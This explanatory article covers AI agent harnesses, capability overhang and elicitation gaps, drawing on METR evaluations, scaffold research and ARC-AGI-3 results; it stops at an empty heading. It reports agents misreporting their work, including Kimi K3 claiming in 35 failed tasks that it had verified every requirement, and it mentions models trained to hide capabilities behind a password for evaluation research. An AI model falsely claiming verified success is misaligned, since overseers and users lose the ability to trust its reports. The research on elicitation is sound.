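# Agent harnesses and the hidden capabilities of deployed AI models

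## What an agent harness is and what capability overhang means

An agent harness, or scaffold, is the software that surrounds an AI language model and lets it carry out a task. The model is a large, fixed set of numbers, called weights, used to compute a continuation of a given text. In a product such as a coding assistant, the harness is the remaining code, which assembles the text given to the model, runs the commands the model proposes, keeps records between steps and ends the work. A model running in a harness that lets it act, see the result and act again is an agent. Changing the harness can enable a model to complete a task it previously failed, even if its weights stay the same. Ability that stays hidden until somebody builds the right harness is one kind of "capability overhang", and it makes it harder to judge what a released model can do or how safe it is.

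For example, if a program's date function fails an automatic test on 29 February, a programmer can paste the function and the error message into a single model call and ask for a correction. The model outputs one new version of the function, without access to the program's other files or any way to run the test. If the fault is elsewhere, the programmer finds out only after copying the answer in.

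An agent can start from the same request, and could use a model with identical weights, but take many more steps. In the example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads several files, runs the existing tests to see what fails, edits the code and runs the tests again. It then fixes a style error and runs the tests once more before producing the finished change.

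### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, explains how Codex does this and is unusually concrete about what the model receives.

The harness first builds the input, or prompt. The programmer may have typed only "fix the failing test", but Codex adds text before that line: instructions written for the particular model, a list of available tools and their arguments, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder. The harness then calls the model. Software converts the prompt into tokens (numbers that stand for word pieces), and the model produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command that prints a file.

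A request is only text, and nothing happens until the harness runs the command. The harness then appends the request and the command's output to the old prompt and calls the model again with the longer prompt. Codex also sends back the model's earlier private reasoning, in encrypted form. The harness has to resend all this because the model retains nothing between calls. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, express this in the notation of control theory. If s is everything on record at a given step, the model receives only c(s), the portion that the harness selects and formats, and its next action depends on c(s) alone. If an agent read the right file ten steps ago but the harness has since dropped the contents, the agent is in practice no better off than if it had never read the file.

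The prompt therefore grows with every step, but each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one call, including its output. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust this window. To prevent this, Codex uses compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter one once the token count passes a threshold. In an early version, users had to trigger compaction manually, and a written summary replaced the history. Codex now compacts automatically, and the shorter history includes an encrypted item meant to preserve more of the model's understanding of the conversation than a summary would.

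Finally, a harness needs a rule for when to stop. Codex ends its turn when the model outputs a message to the user instead of another tool request. The turn can therefore end with a message claiming that the date function is fixed, even if the model hasn't rerun the test. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists this failure in its guidelines for testers, where the agent submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of its allowance left. One fix is for the harness to display the remaining allowance and remind the model to check its work.

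### What each part can change

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. It divides the harness into six jobs: turning raw signals into readable observations, managing context, running the control loop, executing actions, storing state, and verifying or restricting what happens. Engineers usually talk about more tangible parts, each of which does several of these jobs.

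The prompt supplies facts and instructions. A model may not know today's date or how its own tools work, and METR treats such failures as easy to fix, because one paragraph included in every prompt fixes them for all tasks. But if a bug in the harness cuts off the end of the task description, even the strongest model will fail.

Tools determine which actions an agent can take. Without a way to run code, the agent in the example can only guess about its test. But more tools do not always help. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the web-hosting company Vercel in which engineers cut an agent's tools from fifteen to two and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

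Memory covers the conversation history, saved notes and files, and compaction, which summarizes the history so that it fits in the context window. A short summary can omit a detail that the next step needs, while a full one takes up too much of the window. METR classes such problems as "tradeoffs", meaning that a fix for one task may hurt performance on another.

The token budget limits how much text, counted in tokens, an agent may process in one attempt. It runs down quickly because, under the simplest way of counting, every call counts the whole prompt again. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history. The first call uses 1,000 tokens, the second uses 2,000, and after n steps the total is 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2. A budget of 500,000 tokens then lasts for 31 steps, and doubling it adds only 13 more. Providers can reuse computation on the unchanged part of a prompt, so the cost in money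 grows more slowly than the token count. A test with a small budget may therefore end an attempt that was going well.

Checks include test suites, permission gates, and second models that grade the first one's work. In one of the harnesses that METR (2024) built for an early measurement of these effects, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a separately trained scorer picked the best. The scorer changed which actions the harness carried out without changing the weights of the model that proposed them.

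A sub-agent is another agent that the main agent can call on, with its own prompt and context window. In the test-fixing job, a sub-agent might search a large codebase for every place that handles dates and return a short list, which keeps the full search results out of the main agent's window. Zhang and colleagues report that adding one search sub-agent raised several models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, by 2.1 to 2.2 percentage points.

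Engineers call software an orchestration framework when its main job is dividing work among agents. A single loop has one history, and each step follows from the last. An orchestration framework splits a job into pieces, gives each piece to an agent, often with several working at once, and combines the results. The agents may run on different models, in which case the harness must also choose which model acts at each step, as Guo and colleagues point out. Dividing the work gets around the limit of one context window, but it also creates new ways to fail, since the other agents don't receive anything an agent leaves out of its report. The boundary between the two designs is blurry, since a single loop with one search helper is already partway to a framework.

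A more elaborate harness is not necessarily a better one. METR also tested two then well-known open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its own bare-bones agent running the same model.

### Overhang: the history of a word

The word "overhang" entered AI writing through the term "hardware overhang." AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses it for a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist before anyone has written the software. The worry was that once one such system worked, there could suddenly be a great many of them. Usage was never consistent. One forum writer asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, got different answers, and recommended in *Taboo “compute overhang”* that people define the term each time or drop it.

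By 2023 people were using the word "overhang" for models rather than machines. In March of that year Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 "has a capability overhang" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the newly released model could do, so nobody knew all the ways it could plausibly be misused.

OpenAI has since used the phrase in a commercial sense. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) offers usage data as evidence, reporting that a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) uses seven times as much model reasoning as the median user on the same paid plan. OpenAI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy. It is a poor guide to hidden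 ability, because asking a model harder questions does not show that it can do anything new. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), saw the talk of a gap as a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks a clear product-market fit. Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, prefers "product overhang", which Envisioning's *Product Overhang* (2026) defines as the gap between what a model can do today and what current products get out of it. This definition attributes the shortfall to the software around the model, so a better harness can reduce it.

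For a model with fixed weights, capability overhang is capability that the model would show in some harness that exists or could soon be built, but does not show in present tests or uses. The words "could soon be built" matter because, with no limit on the harness, a programmer could write the solution into it and credit the model. METR sets a comparable limit when it tells testers to aim for what a model could do with "plausible amounts" of post-training enhancement. A post-training enhancement is any improvement made after the main training run, whether a prompt, a tool, a new harness or further training (fine-tuning).

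### The elicitation gap and its units

Elicitation is what testers call the work of getting a model to show what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score the same weights could reach with better elicitation. This gap is a number for one test, while an overhang covers everything a model might do.

In March 2024, for example, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, with 500,000 tokens for each. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks in a simple harness. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% in the same harness. Better tools, revised prompts and the choice among eight actions then raised its success rate to 38%.

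That last step is a gain of eight percentage points, which can also be reported as a 27% increase in tasks solved or an 11% cut in tasks failed. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues observe in an analysis of harness effects that going from 94% to 95% can take a larger improvement than going from 50% to 51%. METR's eight-point gain was not statistically significant. METR's staff tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently as an agent, though they still expected "substantial headroom" to remain.

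Nobody observes the upper end of the elicitation gap. Testers know only the best score so far, which a better harness may raise. To get around this, researchers in *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide a capability until the user gives a password, so they knew the capability was there before they tried to draw it out. The paper also notes that people have found abilities in real models long after release.

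Percentages also depend on how hard the tasks are, so METR reports a second kind of measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first pay skilled people to do each task and record how long they take. They then fit a curve to the model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

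A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

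Equal multiples of time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore far easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

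By May 2026 the test's tasks were too short to measure the best models reliably, and METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. They remain weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

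Every time horizon measures a model running in a particular harness, though people quote it as a fact about the model. Before the main run, METR tests the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness for it and fixes obvious faults. The agent then attempts each task six times under a token limit and a time limit, and afterwards staff check whether the token budget was large enough. A different choice at any of these steps could change the measured horizon even if the model's weights stayed the same.

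### A handicapped test and real headroom

Suppose a model scores 46% in one harness and 55% in another. The nine points can mean two quite different things.

The test harness may have lacked something that the deployed product already gives the model, such as a better search tool or a longer budget. In that case the test was handicapped, and customers had the 55% system before the testers knew about it. Alternatively, the 46% may be an accurate score for the best product on sale, and somebody has now built a harness that gets more out of the model. Only this second case, real headroom, adds to what users can already do.

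With T for the score in the test harness, D for the score in the best deployed product and N for the score in a new harness, the full difference splits in two:

N − T = (D − T) + (N − D)

The first bracket is the handicap and the second is the headroom. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard test harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The 9.5-point difference is all handicap, because people were already using Claude Code. If an inventor now brought the same model to 60%, they could advertise a gain of 14.1 points over the standard score, but users would gain only 4.6 points.

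The standard harness is useful to buyers comparing models because it tests every model under the same conditions. The six leading models scored within only 4.9 points of each other in it. For other purposes, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that testers who want to know how a model will perform in ordinary use should run it in the harness people will actually use, and that those who want to know its maximum capability should try several harnesses and take the best score.

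Distinguishing handicap from headroom requires D, the model's score in products already on sale, measured on the same tasks with the same budget. Published comparisons often omit it. GPT-5.4 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, after an automated process revised its harness. Those 7.3 points count as headroom only to the extent that 77.0% exceeds D. The same condition applies to much larger differences, such as one model's range of 62.7% to 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

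Where D is missing, a tester can still read the failed attempts. METR sorts failures into "spurious" ones, which a bug fix or a small change to the harness would resolve on practically any task, and "real" ones, which have no obvious remedy. A crashed tool or a token limit set too low causes a spurious failure, and testers should fix the problem or count the attempt as a success. Reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical idea is a real failure and still counts as one. Sorting failures this way helps testers find handicaps, but it is less useful for ruling out headroom, because a better harness would fix some of METR's "real" failures if someone did the work of building it. METR described the whole scheme as informed guesswork that it had not tested by experiment.

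Headroom becomes a safety risk later, when someone builds the harness, while a handicapped test is already wrong on the day it is published. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as an evaluation that produces an upper bound on the score a model will achieve in a particular deployment setting. A score of 45.9% cannot be an upper bound for a model if customers already get 55.4% with it.

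## Why a loop can do what a single call cannot

Better tools explain some of the gains from a harness, but many successful harnesses are little more than a loop in which the model writes several answers, discards the bad ones and tries again. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) offer three possible reasons why such a simple loop helps even a strong model. The loop may let the model take part in a larger computation than fits into one call, correct the model's errors, or break the task into parts the model can handle. Their experiments mainly test whether the loop adds computing power, and whether training can move that power into the model's weights.

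### Brackets and box puzzles

Gai and colleagues began with tiny models of about 680,000 weights, which they could train from scratch. One task was to write strings of 64 brackets, of four kinds, in which every opening bracket is closed in the right order. Strings balanced this way form a Dyck language, which includes "([])" but not "([)]". The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid with up to three walls.

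Each task had a familiar test set and a shifted one. In the familiar bracket strings, the four kinds of bracket appeared 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, as in training. The shifted strings reversed these frequencies. The rules stayed the same, so a model that had learned only the rules would do equally well on both sets. In Sokoban, short solutions were most common in the familiar set, and long ones of up to 15 moves were most common in the shifted set.

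The researchers trained a base model on correct examples and then put it in a harness. One harness used VGB, a backtracking method from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025). The model proposes a move, and a verifier estimates the chance that the model can still finish correctly. If the move lowers that chance from V to V′, the harness takes the move back with probability 1 − V′/V, or at a small minimum rate if that is higher. For example, if a move halves the chance of success, the harness takes it back half the time. The other harness used A* search, a standard planning algorithm that keeps a list of positions and always explores the most promising one next. At each position, it considered only the model's two most likely moves.

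With A*, the system solved 99% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles and 98% of the shifted ones. For the bracket task, a much cruder harness deleted the last four brackets whenever a verifier flagged a mistake and let the model write them again. This raised accuracy from 94.7% to 99.6% on familiar strings and from 65.0% to 87.3% on shifted ones.

Both harnesses supplied knowledge as well as extra steps, so these gains don't come from looping alone. The verifier behind the 87.3% was a program that always determined correctly whether the string so far was valid, and the A* program encoded the rules of Sokoban.

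### Training a model to imitate its own harness

If a harness only prompts a model to search, the model might learn to search unprompted. To test this, Gai and colleagues recorded everything a harnessed model (the "teacher") did, including its false starts. They then trained a "student" model of the same size and design, with no harness, to write out the whole record in one go.

Students trained only on these records did worse than the base model. Students that started from the base model and trained on a mix of records and ordinary correct solutions ended up close to the base model's performance and well below the teacher's. Using twenty times as many records barely helped, and neither training longer nor adding shifted puzzles closed the gap.

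Larger students did better. With backtracking on Sokoban, the largest student outperformed the teacher on both test sets. With A*, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the students grew from 100,000 weights to several million, but no student matched the teacher. The crude delete-four harness was easier to imitate, though mainly on familiar strings, where same-sized students reached 97.0%. On shifted strings, the best of them reached 68.0%, barely above the base model and far below the teacher's 87.3%.

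Room to write out the working also mattered. In a separate test, researchers trained a small model to evaluate arithmetic expressions with 20 operations and controlled how many steps of working it learned to write before answering. With a harness that checked each proposed step against the correct solution, accuracy was high regardless of the number of steps. Without the harness, accuracy was low when the working was short, rose sharply between 18 and 19 steps, and then matched the accuracy with the harness. High accuracy with the harness was expected because it had the answer key, but the model no longer needed that help once it could write out nearly all the working.

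The most realistic test used Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion weights, on competition mathematics. The harness had no verifier; it collected several independent solutions, then had the same model combine groups of them into new ones. A single call solved about 31% of the problems and 85 calls solved 43.6%. This is the paper's cleanest evidence that repeated calls can help without outside knowledge, though they also use far more text, which can also raise scores. A student model that imitated the process in one pass levelled off near 36%. It recovered most of the gain from small harnesses but collapsed on the deepest ones. A student with 4 billion weights beat the teacher, but a larger model may simply be better at mathematics, so this result doesn't show that the search needed the extra size.

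Training a model to imitate a harness can give it part of the harness's benefit. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained single models on debates among five agents and report an average improvement of 4.8%, nearly matching the debating group. Average gains were 4–6% on familiar kinds of problem and 1–3% on others. Many of the trained models learned from debates between copies of a larger model, which differs from imitating a harness around a model of their own size. Developers can also train a model inside a particular harness, so the boundary between model and harness is not fixed.

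Sometimes a single call cannot imitate a loop because the loop's full record is too long for the model's context window. Gai and colleagues put QED-Nano, a small model built to write mathematical proofs, in the same combining harness. It gave a clear gain with forty calls but not with five to seven. The full record of the forty calls ran to about 1.4 million tokens, far more than the 262,000 that fit in the model's context window.

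### A mathematical limit on single calls

Gai and colleagues also prove that, for one problem, no training method could make the student match the harness. The task is to decide from a map of one-way streets whether a driver can get from one place to another. Checking whether a particular street exists takes a single lookup. A harness can keep a list of the places reached so far, ask the model about one street at a time, add each new place to the list and stop when there are no more to add. This takes at most 10,000 questions on a map of 100 places and always gives the right answer.

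A single call has to answer from the whole map at once. Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers however large the map is. Theorists compare such a model to a circuit of fixed depth whose gates can take majority votes. These circuits solve the class of problems called TC⁰. The street problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, the problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Most theorists believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰. If so, the street problem is one of them, and no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for every map.

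Writing a few notes first doesn't remove this limit. If the length of the notes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, there are few enough possible sets of notes for a circuit to check them all in parallel. For an input of 1,000 symbols, ten yes-or-no notes give only 1,024 possibilities.

The theorem depends on an unproved conjecture and assumes limited numerical precision. It concerns maps of unlimited size, so a model could fail on some maps and still solve every one that a user cares about. It also does not cover long reasoning, because a model that writes thousands of words can keep the list of places in its own text. Its limits are then its context window and its reliability.

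It is also unclear how much credit the model deserves. In the street example, the harness does the whole search and the model only looks up streets, which is close to a programmer writing the solution into the harness.

### Fifty steps, with and without a check

A model that can do every step of a task may still get one of them wrong. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. It completes the whole task with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

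Now suppose the harness checks each step, catches 80% of the errors and allows one retry. A step succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if the first attempt is wrong, the check catches it and the retry is right:

0.98 + (0.02 × 0.80 × 0.98) = 0.9957

The whole task now succeeds about 81% of the time, even though the check misses one error in five.

That figure assumes the check never rejects correct work and a retry is as reliable as a first attempt. If p is the model's reliability per step, c the share of errors the check catches and f the share of correct steps it wrongly rejects, then each step succeeds with probability p + p(1 − p)(c − f). A check therefore helps only if it flags a larger share of wrong steps than of correct ones. The table shows what happens to the 50-step task as these assumptions weaken.

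| Check and retry | Success per step | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 98.00% | 36% |
| Catches 80% of errors, retry as good as a first attempt | 99.57% | 81% |
| Same, but also rejects 10% of correct steps | 99.37% | 73% |
| Catches only 20% of errors | 98.39% | 44% |
| Catches 80%, but half of the retries after an error fail | 98.80% | 55% |
| Catches 80%, but every retry repeats the error | 98.00% | 36% |

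The last two rows describe correlated errors, where the cause of the first failure is still there on the second attempt. A mild correlation does little harm. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, which is 2.87 times as high. If retries in the example failed 2.87 times as often as first attempts, the task would still succeed 78% of the time.

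One source of correlation between errors is the conversation itself. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models make more errors when their own past errors are in the context window, and telling them to check their work does not fully fix this. Dropping older turns helps, at least on tasks that don't depend on them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that past errors no longer had this effect when the models reasoned before answering.

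When errors are nearly independent, a harness can use voting instead of a verifier. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to each step until one answer led by k votes. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, a step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). In the 50-step example, a lead of two votes would raise success from 36% to about 98%. With a lead of three, a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, made more than a million consecutive correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The harness discarded overlong or badly formatted replies because their errors tended to be correlated. It also supplied the strategy, so the result shows reliable execution, not the ability to find a plan.

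Voting fails when the model is usually wrong about a step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few, and more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. With 13 pieces on each side, voting never solved the puzzle. A harness that made the model predict eight moves ahead, so that a bad move could lead to a contradiction later, solved it 76% of the time. Different models struggled with largely different moves, which is a reason to have a second model check the moves.

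A verifier can introduce errors of its own. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which a verifier slightly overrates one choice at every step. If the harness only moves forward, its output drifts from the correct distribution by an amount that grows at least as fast as the square root of the output's length, up to a ceiling. Backtracking removes this dependence on length for a broad class of verifier errors.

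### Feedback from inside and outside the model

The simplest check is to ask the model to review its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tried this on five models with no outside feedback. It worked well on logic puzzles where a proposed answer is easy to test against the conditions, removing about 66% of errors on average and spoiling at most 2.1% of all answers. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all its answers and spoiled 13.25%, so its score fell slightly. It had started with 35% right, so it spoiled 38% of its right answers and repaired 20% of its wrong ones, which means f was larger than c in the formula.

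Outside feedback gives a model information it lacks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers and asked models to improve them. A simulated user's comment raised the repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for a larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a smaller one. Real conversations also showed gains, but human reviewers agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring there. The larger model was also worse at choosing between a repaired and an unrepaired answer when it had needed the comment to fix the error. It chose correctly 72.2% of the time on those questions, compared with 87.7% on questions where it could fix the error unaided.

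Feedback helps a model only if the model can act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Model size was a poor predictor of success, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. In failed attempts, models often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

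In longer tasks, agents often overlook feedback they already have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. When an agent or tool did raise an alarm, the agents usually made a new plan based on the same false belief. The exact counts are provisional because a language model annotated the runs and the researchers have no human agreement figures. The sample also leaves out runs that agents rescued.

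Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, give a more favourable picture of how models respond to a clear error signal. They compared pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same command-line task in two harnesses, OpenHands and PI, and classified 192 responses to signs of failure. The model started 180 of these without a prompt from the harness. It diagnosed the fault or made a targeted repair in 133 cases, and resolved the problem in 116 of them. The outcome usually depended on whether the harness returned the failure to the model in a usable form.

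Two runs by the model Kimi K3 show the difference. In both, the model started an image-editing program and left out the command to quit, so the program hung. One harness, PI, sets no default time limit on commands, so the run waited until the 40-minute deadline. The other, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then worked out what it had forgotten, found that the program had already saved the image, checked it and passed. The model was partly lucky that the file existed, but without the timeout it could not have looked for it.

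A reminder to check again achieved much less. When openJiuwen asked models to re-check every requirement before finishing, they ran more tests, but the re-check did not decide the outcome in any pair the researchers read. Kimi K3 failed 45 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 in that harness. It ended 35 of them with a final report, and in all 35 it claimed to have verified every requirement. In one task, it had to design a simulated games console whose video output exactly matched a hidden reference. It built its own test, reduced the mismatch and then reached zero by comparing frame 60 of one version with frame 40 of the other. When asked to re-check, it spent seven more turns on the same faulty test and again reported a perfect match. The grader, which had the real reference, found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

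## ARC-AGI-3: one model, scores from 62.7% to 99.9%

How much a loop helps also depends on what the harness carries from one call to the next. The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games, because several groups have run the same models on it with different kinds of memory. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

### Games without instructions

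The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each game as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Games have several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones, so a player who forgets what worked on level 2 will struggle on level 5.

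ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The foundation tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55 and keeps another 55 for a competition.

The score measures efficiency, not just success. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation took roughly the median number of moves among those who finished a level as the human baseline, h. If an agent finishes the level in a moves, its score for that level is

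min((h/a)², 1.15)

An agent that needs twice as many moves as people therefore gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels carry more weight, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1, and no game can score above 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Only moves in the game count, so an agent can reason or run code for as long as its budget allows without losing points.

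The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why, and *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes the failures to the models. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth it had observed another key dip the container in paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. In another, it finished level 1 while misinterpreting what a click did, then carried the mistake into level 2 and got stuck.

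### Two settings

OpenAI's staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traces much of the low scores to the official harness.

After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, though Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also used rolling truncation, dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board written out as text takes about 4,000 characters, so the history had room for at most 43 boards. In the official run on the public games, Sol made 10,619 moves, or about 425 per game. By the end of an attempt that long, the harness had dropped at least nine-tenths of the boards.

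OpenAI reran the games with two settings changed. It turned on retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning available in later steps of the same task, and it replaced truncation with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past level 1.

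OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. Customers already had these features when the foundation published the lower score, so the 25-point gain comes almost entirely from removing a handicap in the original test. The gain also casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5. A model that discovers a rule and then fails to use it may be bad at forming plans, or it may have lost the reasoning in which it made the plan. The replays alone aren't enough to tell which.

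### Why forgetting costs both points and money

Suppose that in a game the player must turn a bucket and then dip it in paint. A model spends its first dozen moves trying keys and works out in its private reasoning that the bucket's direction determines which side gets painted.

If the harness discards this reasoning, the next prompt contains the moves and the boards but not the conclusion, so the model has to work out the rule again on every later turn before it can choose a move. In an invented example, working out the rule and choosing a move takes 2,000 tokens, while choosing a move takes only 300 once the rule is known. Over 100 moves, an agent that loses its reasoning produces 200,000 tokens, and one that keeps it produces about 32,000. That ratio is close to the sixfold saving that OpenAI measured.

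Repeating the work also gives the model more chances to get it wrong. It may read the same evidence differently on move 41 than on move 40, and abandon a plan halfway through. OpenAI found that Sol followed more coherent strategies once it could see its earlier reasoning.

Truncation also removes the evidence itself. Once the first dozen boards are gone, the agent can recover the rule only by experimenting again, which uses up moves. If people need 30 moves for the level and the agent needs those 30 plus 24 more to repeat its 12 experiments twice, its score falls from 100% to (30/54)², or 31%. Each extra move also adds to the bill, because the model has to process a history close to its maximum length.

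The official test stops an agent that uses five times as many moves as the human baseline on a level. The agent loses little on that level, since finishing it so late would earn 4% at most, but it also loses its chance at the later levels, which carry the most weight. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect on scores as negligible, but in one experiment on Sol by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raising the limits on moves and time lifted the score from 47.3% to 51.7%.

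### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's features for managing context, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

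| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

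The two headline figures come from different effort settings. With effort held equal, Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness, by 35.9 points at maximum effort, 45.1 points at high effort and 80.5 points at low effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost about $2,600 less.

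If "none" in that row means that the model does no private reasoning, there was little reasoning to retain, and most of the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from how the harness kept the rest of the conversation. This is an inference, because the foundation did not test the two features separately.

Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, even though more thinking usually costs more. This is probably because a model that understands a game sooner makes fewer moves. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and the foundation offers no explanation. The foundation's policy is to use a single run for each result, so differences of a point or two among the Provider Adapter scores mean very little.

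On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, it still used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Across all runs, the Provider Adapter was about 3.66 times faster.

Astra partly made up for the missing memory in the Standard harness by taking very good notes. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. This may help explain why it scored 62.7% in that harness when Sol had scored 7.8%. With its memory intact and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

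### Beyond the provider's settings

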